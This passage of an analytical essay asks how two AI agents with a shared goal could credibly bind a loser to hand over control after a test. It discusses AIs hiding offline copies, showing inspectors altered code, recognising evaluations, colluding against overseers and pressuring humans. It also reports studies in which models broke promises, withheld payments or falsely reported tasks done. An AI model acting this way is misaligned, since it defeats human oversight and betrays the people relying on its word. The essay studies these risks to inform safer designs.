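More generally, when two agents share a goal, a successor with averaged beliefs chooses the plan with the highest average of their two expectations. No other plan can look better to both of them, because it would then have a higher average. When each AI wants things for itself, averaging their beliefs gives weight to opinions that should not count, such as the first AI's doubts about the second AI's guess, although the first AI does not care what the second one wins. Critch and Russell's rule measures each party's gains by that party's own beliefs, so a machine that followed it would try both combinations.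 Dai concluded that two rational AIs might refuse to merge into a rational one but agree to merge into one that standard theory calls irrational, a choice that A and B do not face.

### Can B tell whether A has really changed?

These changes are useful only if the other agent can detect them. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if each player could always replace its program with one that acted differently but looked the same to the other player, reading programs would sustain no outcome that the players could not sustain without reading them. For example, if A could swap its compliant code for code that fights after a loss, and B could not see the difference, reading A's code would give B no more reason to trust A.

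The same paper simulates populations of eight small programs that have only partial information about each other. In one set of runs, programs cooperated only if they were at least 80% confident that they were facing a suitable partner. The programs always ended up defecting when signals removed 47% of the uncertainty about an opponent's identity, but always ended up cooperating when signals removed 48%. Programs that required certainty needed complete transparency to cooperate. These thresholds depend on the particular programs, but they suggest that a small improvement in inspection could sometimes greatly increase cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues also warn that AI agents able to trust one another in this way might collude against their human overseers.

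B would first have difficulty knowing whether the code it has read is the code A runs. A could show B a harmless file and run another. A could let B inspect the computers A is using to communicate, but those might hold only an altered copy made for the inspection. A trusted company that hosted both agents could report which files were running. Freeman's method needs no such company, because both agents watch the replacement being built and start it themselves. They would still have to trust the chips and the software tools they used.

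Revealing information can be dangerous. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (Di Giovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes a country that could prevent a war by letting inspectors see how strong its army is. The inspectors would also discover a weak point that the other side could attack, so the country keeps them out and the war goes ahead. An AI that reveals its code may expose security flaws in the same way. The paper proposes devices that disclose information only to a counterpart whose device makes matching commitments. Miller and colleagues suggest a program that examines an agent's code and reports only the agent's goal.

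Hidden copies are harder to rule out. A could store its old self offline, to start up again on a certain date or after a loss, and no inspection of A's known computers would reveal it. But a copy needs resources to fight. If, as before, its chance of winning equals its share of the total resources, it would fight only if it had more than about a fifth of them. B can therefore concentrate on tracking factories, money and computers, which are harder to hide than a file. This helps less if the copy has time to gather new resources before B or the successor carries out the plan.

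The change also has to last. An agent that keeps learning may gradually and unintentionally lose a value or rule that it adopted before the test. Suppose that A's change and B's each survive until settlement with probability r, and that an agent whose change has worn off will fight after losing. Each agent then values the wager at 40 + 40r lives. If each of 50 updates had a 1% chance of erasing the change, r would be about 61% and the wager would be worth about 64 lives, so even an unreliable change is better than none. A and B could stop learning until settlement, but that would be a serious drawback if the test took years. They could instead keep the settlement program outside the part of the agent that learns and let it hold the keys to the agent's resources. The program would then have the same limits as a smart contract.

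Even imperfect checks by B could deter a calculating agent. If A pretends to change, it gains only 2.4 lives if B does not notice and loses 40 if B does, so pretending is a mistake if B has more than about a 6% chance of noticing. If A had hidden enough resources to keep control without a fight, it would expect 90 lives from an undetected deception, and B would need at least a 20% chance of noticing to deter it.

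For large neural networks, it is hard to know whether inspection offers even that. An inspector can confirm that two files of network weights are identical and watch how a network behaves when it is told that it has lost, but neither check shows what the network would do after a real loss. Duclaux and colleagues point out that an agent can pass every test and still act differently on untested inputs, so tests deter bad behaviour only if the agent cannot distinguish them from real situations. Researchers already worry that AI systems may recognise when they are being evaluated.

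In 2023 Di Giovanni and Clifton wrote that existing systems lacked the transparency and ability to commit that their model assumed. In November 2026 Duclaux and colleagues could prove how small programs would treat each other, but wrote that much work remained before they could extend this to language models. They expect mechanistic interpretability, which studies the computations inside a network, to help because it might identify features that let one agent predict another's behaviour. For now, if A is a large neural network, B has to judge it mainly by its past behaviour.

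## Do present AI agents keep agreements they would gain by breaking?

In 2026, researchers ran several experiments on whether language models keep their agreements. In all of those where breaking a promise brought a gain, the models were playing for their own payoffs, so the results apply only indirectly to A and B.

### Announcements in one-shot games

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models in six one-round games. Each model received the rules, the action it had publicly announced, and the other players' announcements, then chose its real action in private. The tests covered every distinct combination of announcements for groups of three, four and five players. On average, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios, with Gemini 3 Flash highest at 68% and Qwen3-30B lowest at 29%. Qwen3-30B also missed most of the gains available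 in one of the harder games, so its lower rate may partly reflect a weaker ability to calculate what would benefit it.

Shi and colleagues sort these departures by their effect on the player and on the group. The last column of the table shows how often models made each kind of departure when they had the chance.

| Class | Player's payoff | Group's welfare | Example | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
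| Win-win | Rises | Does not fall | Withdrawing an offer to volunteer when someone else has also volunteered | 73% |
| Selfish | Rises | Falls | Ordering an expensive dish after announcing a cheap one, when the table splits the bill | 38% |
| Altruistic | Does not rise | Rises | Ordering a cheap dish after announcing an expensive one | 28% |
| Sabotaging | Does not rise | Does not rise | Withdrawing as the only volunteer | 19% |

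In the altruistic departures, the player breaks its word and others benefit, which seems closest to A's reason for reneging. But in most of them the player gives up nothing. These come from a game in which everyone fishes the same lake, and the lake collapses if the total catch is too large. If the announced catches would destroy the lake, a player may save it by catching nothing, and that player gets zero whether or not it keeps its word.

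In the restaurant game, a diner at a table of three loses 3 points by switching to the cheap dish. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the three GPT-5 models never switched, while Llama-3.3-70B switched every time it had announced the expensive dish. The researchers had told every model to maximise its own payout, so Llama may have miscalculated.

If two agents share a goal, no departure from their agreement can be classed as selfish or altruistic, because the player's payoff equals the group's welfare. By A's probabilities, fighting after a loss saves about nine more lives than complying, so it is a win-win departure, but by B's probabilities it is sabotage. The classification works in these games because everyone knows the payoffs.

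The 73% rate for win-win departures is therefore at least as relevant to A as the 28% rate for altruistic ones. It suggests that a promise does little to restrain a model when breaking it seems to harm nobody. But most of these departures really were harmless, whereas B would object strongly to A breaking its promise.

The researchers also wrote the announcements themselves, so that every model would face the same temptations. They expect that models which break assigned commitments would also break commitments they chose themselves, but they did not test this. A model might take a promise more seriously if it had chosen to make it and received something in return. The classification also assumes that the other players do what they announced, so a model that expected them to lie might have broken its own announcement in self-defence.

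GPT-5.1 rated the reasoning behind 20,428 broken promises, and for most models, the majority showed little or no awareness that the model was breaking a promise. The researchers had asked for only brief reasoning, however, so a model could have noticed without writing it down.

### Performing a supply contract

*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) studied agreements that take longer to carry out. In its main setting, a customer pays a caterer in six instalments, with a delivery between each payment and the next. No court enforces the contract, and the two sides cannot talk once it begins.

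The experiment had two parts. In the first, Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol negotiated contracts with one another. In the second, fresh copies of the models carried out 180 contracts the researchers had generated, so no model had to keep an agreement it had made. Each model's partner was a program that honoured the contract until the model broke it. The table gives the share of games in which the model was the first to break the contract.

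| Model | As customer | As supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 27% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 44% | 16% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90% | 29% |

GPT-5.6 Sol typically paid until it had received all the goods and then withheld the last payment. It made about five of every six payments and ended up with 366 units of value, compared with 344 for a program that kept its side of the contract. The last payment is the part of the contract most like the settlement of a wager, because the partner could not retaliate if it was withheld.

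In environments where prices and deliveries varied at random, the models broke contracts about as often when a careful supplier had a 95% chance of fulfilling them as when it had a 55% chance, so difficulty does not explain the breaches. A preliminary analysis of the models' reasoning, done with the help of a language model, classed 94% of the customers' breaches and 56% of the suppliers' as deliberate. In one game, a Claude Opus 5 supplier stopped delivering partway through because the remaining payments no longer covered its costs. These models ran with high reasoning settings, which may be why they showed more awareness than those in Shi and colleagues' games.

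Adding a sentence or two to the instructions greatly reduced the rate of breaches, to between 2.8% and 13.1%. In one version, the researchers told the model to avoid being the first to violate the contract and to plan ahead so that it would not be forced to. In another, they told it that it was in a repeated game and that a violation might lose it future contracts with the same partner. With these instructions, the models also earned less, and suppliers did substantially worse than the program that kept its contracts.

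No future contracts existed, so the warning worked only because the model believed it. A and B could not honestly give such a warning for a one-off wager. They could use the direct instruction, which is a simple way to add compliance to an agent's goal. But the catering models gave up only some profit by obeying it, whereas A would have to obey while believing that doing so would lead to deaths.

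The negotiations are another reason for A and B to be careful. In the environment with the most uncertainty and the least valuable goods, only three of the nine pairings of models reached contracts that benefited both sides on average. The models also rarely planned for things going wrong unless the researchers suggested it. A wager needs clauses that cover such problems, for example a late test or an unclear result.

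### Contracts as code and contracts in plain language

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tests models on agreements they negotiate themselves. In its benchmark, CT-Bench, two copies of the same model cross a board of red and blue squares. Each step uses up a chip of the square's colour. One player starts with red chips and the other with blue, so on most boards at least one of them needs help. A player can promise to supply the chips for its partner's later steps and then refuse.

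Six models played on 80 boards, with and without a contract agreed at the start. One kind of contract listed the squares each player would pay for, and another divided the points for reaching the goal. The game carried out both automatically. In the third kind, the players' negotiation served as the contract, and a separate model read it at every turn to judge whether it covered the next step.

| Contract | Promises broken | Joint reward, as a share of the maximum | Games in which both players finished |
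|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 77% | 60% |
| Code that pays for listed squares | 29% | 89% | 79% |
| Code that shares points | 30% | 78% | 62% |
| Plain language, read by a judge | 33% | 75% | 57% |

The table counts only broken promises that were made outside the contract, and their rate hardly changed. Some were not deliberate, since a player may have run out of chips. The code that paid for listed squares improved results because players relied on promises less often, making 38% fewer of them. The code could take the payment because every chip was inside the game, but a contract on a ledger cannot seize a factory. The rates are also averages across models that differed widely. Without a contract, Haiku 4.5 broke 1% of its promises and Qwen-3-30B broke 94%.

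On boards where each player needed the other, both finished 46% of the time with a plain-language contract and 61% with none. Misreading by the judge doesn't explain the gap, since the judge made only three errors in 1,155 approved moves. The players seem to have assumed that their agreement covered more than it did, and so arranged too little extra help. A and B should therefore list exactly which resources the loser must hand over.

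On some boards, one player controls the last squares before the goal and no longer needs its partner once its own route is safe. These players broke 30% of their promises at those squares without a contract, and 21% when a contract gave them a stake in the partner's success. A shared goal gives agents the largest possible stake in each other's success, so it might also reduce broken promises when agents agree, as these players did, about which moves would help. When agents disagree about that, Van den Steen's model predicts that a larger stake makes them less compliant.

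### Promises that fail without temptation

An agent can also break its word when it gains nothing from it. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, put models in a simulated office chat. In a typical episode, the assistant has promised Alice to book a room once the agenda is final, and then a colleague tells it not to bother. Only Alice, or someone she or the operator has authorised, can release the assistant from this promise.

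Without a stated rule on who may cancel a request, GPT-6.1 Sol dropped the promise in 83% of runs after a direct cancellation from a colleague with no authority, and Qwen3.8-27B did so in 89%. Across direct cancellations, hints and automated notices, a one-paragraph policy stating who may cancel cut GPT-6.1 Sol's rate of wrongly dropping promises from 28% to 1%. Smaller models made the opposite mistake of acting on a request after it had been validly cancelled. Qwen3.5-9B still booked the room in 69% of runs after Alice herself had cancelled, apparently because it lost track of her message.

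Wei and colleagues also let five of the models keep a written record of their promises. Without the policy, the record made matters worse in one respect, because the models marked unauthorised cancellations as valid in 42% to 85% of runs. GPT-6 Luna handled 83% of cases correctly with both the record and the policy, compared with 49% with the policy alone.

A wager would need a similar rule that only B can release A from the settlement. Otherwise an onlooker who shared A's theory could tell A to keep the resources, and A might treat that as permission. A could also be too quick to believe that the test was faulty. When a colleague claimed that the promised action was impossible, GPT-6.1 Sol used the tool to check the claim in only 65% of runs, and four of the other models did so in at most 35%.

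AI models sometimes make promises they cannot keep. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave models requests such as a reminder for the next morning. In one condition, the models had no tools and would not run again until the user sent another message. Four small open models failed in 46% of their replies. In 37% they promised something they could not do, and in 9% they falsely reported that they had already done it. GPT-6.1 Sol failed in 4%, though it also judged the replies.

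Telling the small models about these limits cut their failures to 25%. When they did have a scheduling tool, the same information made no difference, and they sometimes promised a reminder without setting one. Checking each reply with a second program and asking the model to rewrite the faulty ones removed more failures but did not make the models use the tool.

A's promise to hand over control could be empty in the same way, because A may not be running when the result arrives, or its operator may control the resources. B should ask A to set up the transfer when it promises, and should check that the mechanism exists.

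### What selfish games can show about a shared goal

None of these five studies tests agents that share a goal but disagree about the facts. In the experiments with selfish agents, several capable models told to maximise a payoff often treated a promise as one more consideration, not as a constraint. An instruction to save as many lives as possible also tells a model to maximise something, so a model that withholds a final payment to maximise profit could well withhold control to maximise lives saved. Until someone has tested this, B should not rely on A's promise alone.

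The rates do not carry over to wagers over control, where they could be too high or too low. A model may be more willing to break its word to save lives than to make money, because it can regard the breach as the right thing to do. Or its training may have made it especially reluctant to hold on to power after agreeing to give it up.

A also gains by fighting only if it is still confident in its own theory after losing the test, whereas the customer in the catering game knows that keeping the last payment will leave it better off. A model might abandon its theory too easily. GPT-6.1 Sol readily dropped a promise on a colleague's say-so, which suggests that some models defer to whoever spoke last. A loser that gave in for this reason would not be keeping its word in any useful sense, and might change sides again when someone else objected.

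### An experiment with agents that disagree

To fill this gap, researchers would first have to create a real disagreement. Telling a model that it is 90% confident in a theory may only lead it to role-play that confidence. Instead, researchers could train two copies of a model on different invented records about, say, how a fictional disease spreads. The copies would discuss the evidence, and the researchers would continue only with pairs that still disagreed. Both copies in a pair would receive the same score, the number of lives saved, with no credit for being in charge.

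Each pair would negotiate its own wager and make its own promises. The researchers would run a test of known accuracy and let the loser choose between handing over control and fighting for it. They would also ask each agent how confident it was in its theory, once before the test and once after. A loser whose confidence had fallen below one half would have no reason to fight, so its compliance would not be evidence that it keeps its promises.

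The table uses the numbers from the running example to show what three kinds of agent would do after losing. The third dislikes breaking a promise as much as it dislikes 20 deaths.

| Condition | Cares only about lives | Treats its promise as binding | Counts a broken promise as 20 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% test, 100 lives at stake | Fights | Complies | Complies |
| 80% test, 1,000 lives at stake | Fights | Complies | Fights |
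| 90% test, 100 lives at stake | Complies | Complies | Complies |
| 80% test, 100 lives at stake, no promise made | Fights | Fights | Fights |

The experiment needs a condition in which losers promise nothing. If they handed over control just as often in that condition, the promise would not be what made them comply. Raising the stakes would show whether losers' reluctance to break a promise has a limit. The researchers would need about 200 losers in each condition to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a refusal rate of 10% from one of 20%.

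They could also run a selfish version that gave the loser 31 points for complying and 40 for fighting. The gain from reneging would be the same as in the first condition in the table, but the points would belong to the loser alone. Comparing the two would show how far results like those of Sajja and colleagues apply to agents with a shared goal.

A model that recognised it was in an experiment might behave better than usual. Researchers could make this less likely by building the wager into ordinary work. For example, two coding agents might disagree about which design would meet a client's needs, and agree to let a pilot test decide which of them directs the shared computers. The loser would still have access to those computers, and the researchers could check whether it kept using them for its own design.

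## Should the loser be bound when it may be right?

Escrow, smart contracts and self-modification could all make A hand over control while it still believed that doing so would probably lead to more deaths. A would sometimes be right, because the 80%-accurate test favours the false theory one time in five. In those cases the loser has the better plan, and its compliance saves nobody, whereas a fight at even odds would save 40 lives on average. In the other four cases out of five, compliance saves 100 lives and a fight still saves 40 on average. Overall, compliance saves an average of 80 lives and fighting saves 40.

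No rule can release only the losers who are right, because nobody knows which losers those are when the wager has to be settled. Their confidence doesn't identify them, since A and B would each be 69% confident after losing. A rule that excused confident losers would therefore excuse whichever of them lost, and the wager would be worth 40 again.

A also has little reason to complain. It knew before the test that if it lost, its theory would probably still be true, and it accepted the wager because B was taking the same risk. Someone who started out undecided between the theories would also want A to comply. Only someone who started out more than 86% confident in A's theory would rather see A fight.

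### Do both agents gain, or do they only think so?

This argument relies on both agents having wanted the wager. Economists usually treat unanimous preference as decisive, a rule they call the Pareto principle, and Critch and Russell's theorem assumes it. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, objects that people can want the same thing for reasons that contradict each other.

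Mongin imagines a poor country with old traditions, separated by a river from a richer and fast-changing neighbour. An international organisation will pay for a bridge if the people agree. One group wants the bridge because it expects foreign goods and techniques to end a way of life it considers backward. The other group treasures that way of life and wants the bridge because it expects only a little extra convenience. Mongin calls this spurious unanimity and argues that it gives the organisation no reason to build.

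*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2014) proposes a test based on a similar worry. The test accepts a deal only if everyone affected prefers it given their own beliefs, and would still prefer it under some belief that they all shared. Suppose Ann and Bill have a dollar each and bet on whether oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year. Ann puts the chance at two thirds and Bill at one third, so both expect to gain. The test rejects the bet because no single probability would let both of them expect to gain. It can still accept a deal in which an investor who doubts a start-up funds it in return for half the profit, because both the investor and the founder would expect to gain if they shared the founder's optimistic belief.

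Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2012), in slides for *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs*, describe a $100 bet between Joe, who is 90% sure that a pillow has natural filling, and Bob, who is 90% sure that the filling is artificial. To settle the bet they must cut the pillow open and split the $50 cost of replacing it. Each expects to gain $55, but together they are sure to lose $50. The 2014 paper of the same name calls an allocation inefficient if it is inefficient under every weighted average of the parties' beliefs.

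Neither criterion can rule out a wager between agents with a shared goal. If A prefers the wager under its own beliefs, B would too if it held those beliefs, so there is always a common belief under which both prefer it. Considering mixtures of their beliefs does not help either. For example, A and B each value a bet on the weather in a distant town at 82 lives, so the bet is also worth 82 lives under every mixture of their beliefs.

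A stricter check is to ask outsiders whose beliefs are not mixtures of A's and B's. Gilboa and colleagues allow for such beliefs because if each party may be wrong, all of them may be. An undecided outsider values the weather bet at 50 lives, not 82. An outsider who shares A's 90% confidence about the weather and B's 90% confidence about the theories values it at 18 (0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 90) and would prefer a fight.

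The 80% test does much better, because the wager is worth 80 to anyone who accepts the test's accuracy. A and B also have the same reason to want it, since control will go to the agent with the true theory four times out of five. In the weather bet, A expects rain and B expects none, so their reasons conflict as they do in Mongin's bridge example. The objection is therefore a good reason not to enforce wagers on unrelated facts, but it has little force against wagers on informative tests.

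The problem could return if the agents were wrong about the test. Another of Mongin's examples shows how two people can agree and both be mistaken. Each privately draws a ball from an urn with few white balls, puts it back, and judges whether the total number of white balls drawn is even. Someone who drew white will think this unlikely, because the other ball is probably black. If both say it is unlikely, an observer can infer that both drew white, so the total is two, which is even. The mistake disappears once they hear each other's answers and revise their own. A and B should likewise share what they know about the test before relying on a figure of 80%. They have some margin for error, since the wager beats a fight if the test is right more than 40% of the time.

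### What if new evidence arrives later?

A could accept all this and still object that it learned something important after fixing the terms. Durfee and Singh (2015), in *Commitment Semantics for Sequential Decision Making Under Reward Uncertainty*, consider what a commitment requires of an agent that is still learning. They note that earlier theories let an agent drop a joint goal once it believed the goal was no longer worth pursuing. They doubt that an agent should be free to desert its partner whenever it finds something slightly better, since they think a promise to help unless a better goal comes along is worthless.

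One proposal is that an agent keeps its commitment if it follows a plan that, in expectation, achieves the promised result with at least the promised probability. For example, a robot can open a gate for a person using a switch that works 70% of the time. At each step, there is a 10% chance that a crowd appears and makes waiting at the switch worse for the robot. The robot can promise to follow a plan that opens the gate by a certain time with a stated probability, though it cannot promise that the gate will open. The plan can include leaving if the crowd appears, provided the promised probability already allows for this.

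A's commitment could work the same way if the agents listed in advance which later evidence would change who has control. An exception such as "unless A is confident that B is wrong" would release A after almost any loss. A second test named beforehand would be much harder to abuse. Suppose they agree that the result of a 95% test will override the result of the first if the new test becomes available before the winner carries out its plan. If it does, the wager is worth 95 lives instead of 80.

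The clause also makes the first loss easier to accept. A expects 31 lives if B keeps control for good, but 95 if the better test decides. A therefore prefers complying to fighting if it thinks there is more than about a 14% chance that the test will arrive in time and that B will respect the result. But B may not want to respect it, because winning the first test leaves B 97% confident that it is right, and losing the 95% test would only reduce that to 65%. B would then have a reason to renege, and it would hold the resources. A and B could avoid this by keeping the stake in escrow until the time for a second test had passed.

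Retests also need a limit. If an agent with a false theory could demand three more runs of the 80% test and needed to win only one, it would regain control 49% of the time. A weaker test should not override a stronger one. If the latest result always decided who had control, and the last test was right only 60% of the time, the value of the wager would fall to 60 lives.

Open-ended renegotiation gives the loser more freedom but makes the deal less secure for the winner. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) considers deals that powerful states or individuals might make before advanced AI transforms the world. It suggests that two powers could share resources for, say, 20 years and then negotiate again. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 also allowed a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories did not know how valuable the continent's resources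 would be. But whoever is stronger at the review can demand better terms. If both sides foresee this, they may race to strengthen their positions, and the original deal may collapse before it expires.

Forethought also suggests letting an agreed future AI model cancel a deal that was unwise given what the parties could have known when they made it. The model would have to separate such mistakes from regret at losing. A could fairly complain that both agents had overlooked a published flaw in the test, but not that its theory might still be true, because it had allowed for that when it accepted the wager. Durfee and Singh's standard supports the same distinction, since the plan already allowed for bad luck.

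The essay's case for binding people early applies less well to A and B. Its deals resemble insurance in that they depend on shared uncertainty, so nobody will make them once the facts are known. A and B share a goal, so if they waited until the facts were clear, they would agree on the plan and need no wager. They should bind themselves early only if waiting would lead to too many deaths or to a fight in the meantime.

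### What if someone rigged or misread the test?

A agreed to abide by a fair test, so proof that B had rigged it should release A. But losing makes rigging look more likely. Suppose A thought beforehand that there was a 10% chance B would rig the test. A would lose a rigged test every time but expected to lose an honest one only 26% of the time. After losing, A should put the chance of rigging at 30%. If A had started with an estimate above 21%, it would now think B had probably cheated, even if B was honest.

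A rule that lets the loser refuse on suspicion would therefore excuse many losers of fair tests. A and B could instead seal the result while they inspect the equipment and the measurements, with labels hidden so that neither can tell which theory the data support. Each would have to raise its objections before they opened the result. They would need a reviewer for any faults that became visible only afterwards. If the reviewer wrongly cancelled 5% of honest tests and each cancellation led to a fight, the wager's value would fall by only two lives.

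The penalty for rigging also affects whether B cheats. B values certain control at 90 lives and an honest wager at 80. If proof of rigging only cancels the wager and leads to a fight, B has reason to cheat unless the chance of detection is above 20%. If proof gives A control, a chance above 12.5% is enough to deter B, but this harsher rule gives A a stronger motive to plant evidence.

A machine that acts automatically on a test result can do the wrong thing even when nobody has rigged the test. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) describes how an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing both people on board. The operators had one minute to override the system but trusted it. A right to object protects A only if whoever hears the objection has time to examine it and is willing to overrule the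 machine.

### Can agents misuse the power to bind themselves?

An agent that can bind itself to keep a promise can usually bind itself to carry out a threat. Hammond and colleagues call the ability to make credible commitments "dual-use" for this reason. A ransomware gang, for example, would earn more if it could guarantee that it would restore victims' files after payment. Hammond and colleagues also describe Perimeter, a Soviet system designed to ensure a nuclear launch even if an attack had disabled the country's leaders. It made retaliation more credible, but left little chance to stop a launch once something had triggered the system.

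Agents with a shared goal could also threaten each other. A cannot win control by threatening an ordinary fight, because B values a fight at 40 and A's control at only 10. But A could bind itself to destroy all the resources unless B gave way. B would then expect to save 10 lives by yielding and none by resisting. The table shows what A expects if each agent chooses before seeing the other's choice.

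| | B offers the wager | B binds itself to the threat |
|---|---|---|
| A offers the wager | 80 | 10 |
| A binds itself to the threat | 90 | 0 |

A does better by threatening if it thinks the chance that B will threaten is less than half. B reasons the same way. If each threatens half the time, they destroy everything in a quarter of cases, and each expects 45 lives, which is not much better than a fight.

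Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that agents who care only about consequences can get caught in races to commit first, as when a driver in a game of Chicken throws out the steering wheel. This pushes them to commit before they have thought carefully. In one of his examples, two AI systems each resolve to punish bullies severely, but have slightly different ideas of what counts as a fair demand. When they meet years later, their commitments lock them into war. Kokotajlo presents this as a danger worth studying, not as the outcome he expects by default.

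B could discourage threats by resisting some of them. If B gave in slightly less than eight times in nine, A would expect fewer than 80 lives from threatening and would do better to offer the wager. This works only if A knows B's policy before committing. If A has already committed, B's resistance destroys everything.

In an April 2026 research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk describes two AI systems that each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a disputed resource, then discover too late that the other has done the same. The agenda proposes safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents bargain that leave all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. One is to honour the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. Another is a surrogate goal, where an agent designs its successor to care about something new slightly more than about the original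 goal. If system B's successor cared in this way about preventing the deletion of a certain file, system A might threaten the file instead of the resources, and nobody would die if A carried out the threat.

For A and B, a simulated fight at even odds would be worth 50 lives, compared with 40 for a real one, because it would destroy nothing. But a less destructive fight can tempt a loser to renege. After losing a test that was right 88% of the time, A would expect about 45 lives from complying, so it would do better to comply than to fight a real fight, but better still to renege if the fight would be simulated. According to the agenda, which discusses this danger in general terms, agents will accept such an improvement only if it does not lead their counterparts to demand more. A would have to promise to settle whenever it would have settled under the threat of a real fight, and B would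 need some way to check.

The Center on Long-Term Risk expects AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but worries that early decisions could rule them out. A developer might forbid its AI from changing its own values without human approval. If a war then killed the humans who could give that approval, the AI could no longer adopt a surrogate goal. The Center's agenda also leaves open when each agent would choose to take part, and how well agents must be able to verify what their counterparts would have done in other circumstances.

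A and B can reduce these dangers by binding themselves only to settle this wager, using devices that cannot also enforce threats. An escrow account that releases the stake to the winner gives neither agent a new way to destroy anything. A general power to rewrite one's goals is much riskier because an agent could also use it to commit to threats.

Hammond and colleagues recommend keeping humans involved in high-stakes decisions, but acknowledge that some commitments may be credible only if no human can intervene. The losing agent would pressure anyone who could cancel the settlement. As a compromise, humans could have the power to pause the transfer and stop both agents from using the stake, but not to return it to the loser. A would then have less reason to seek a pause, although every pause would delay the plan and people might die as a result.
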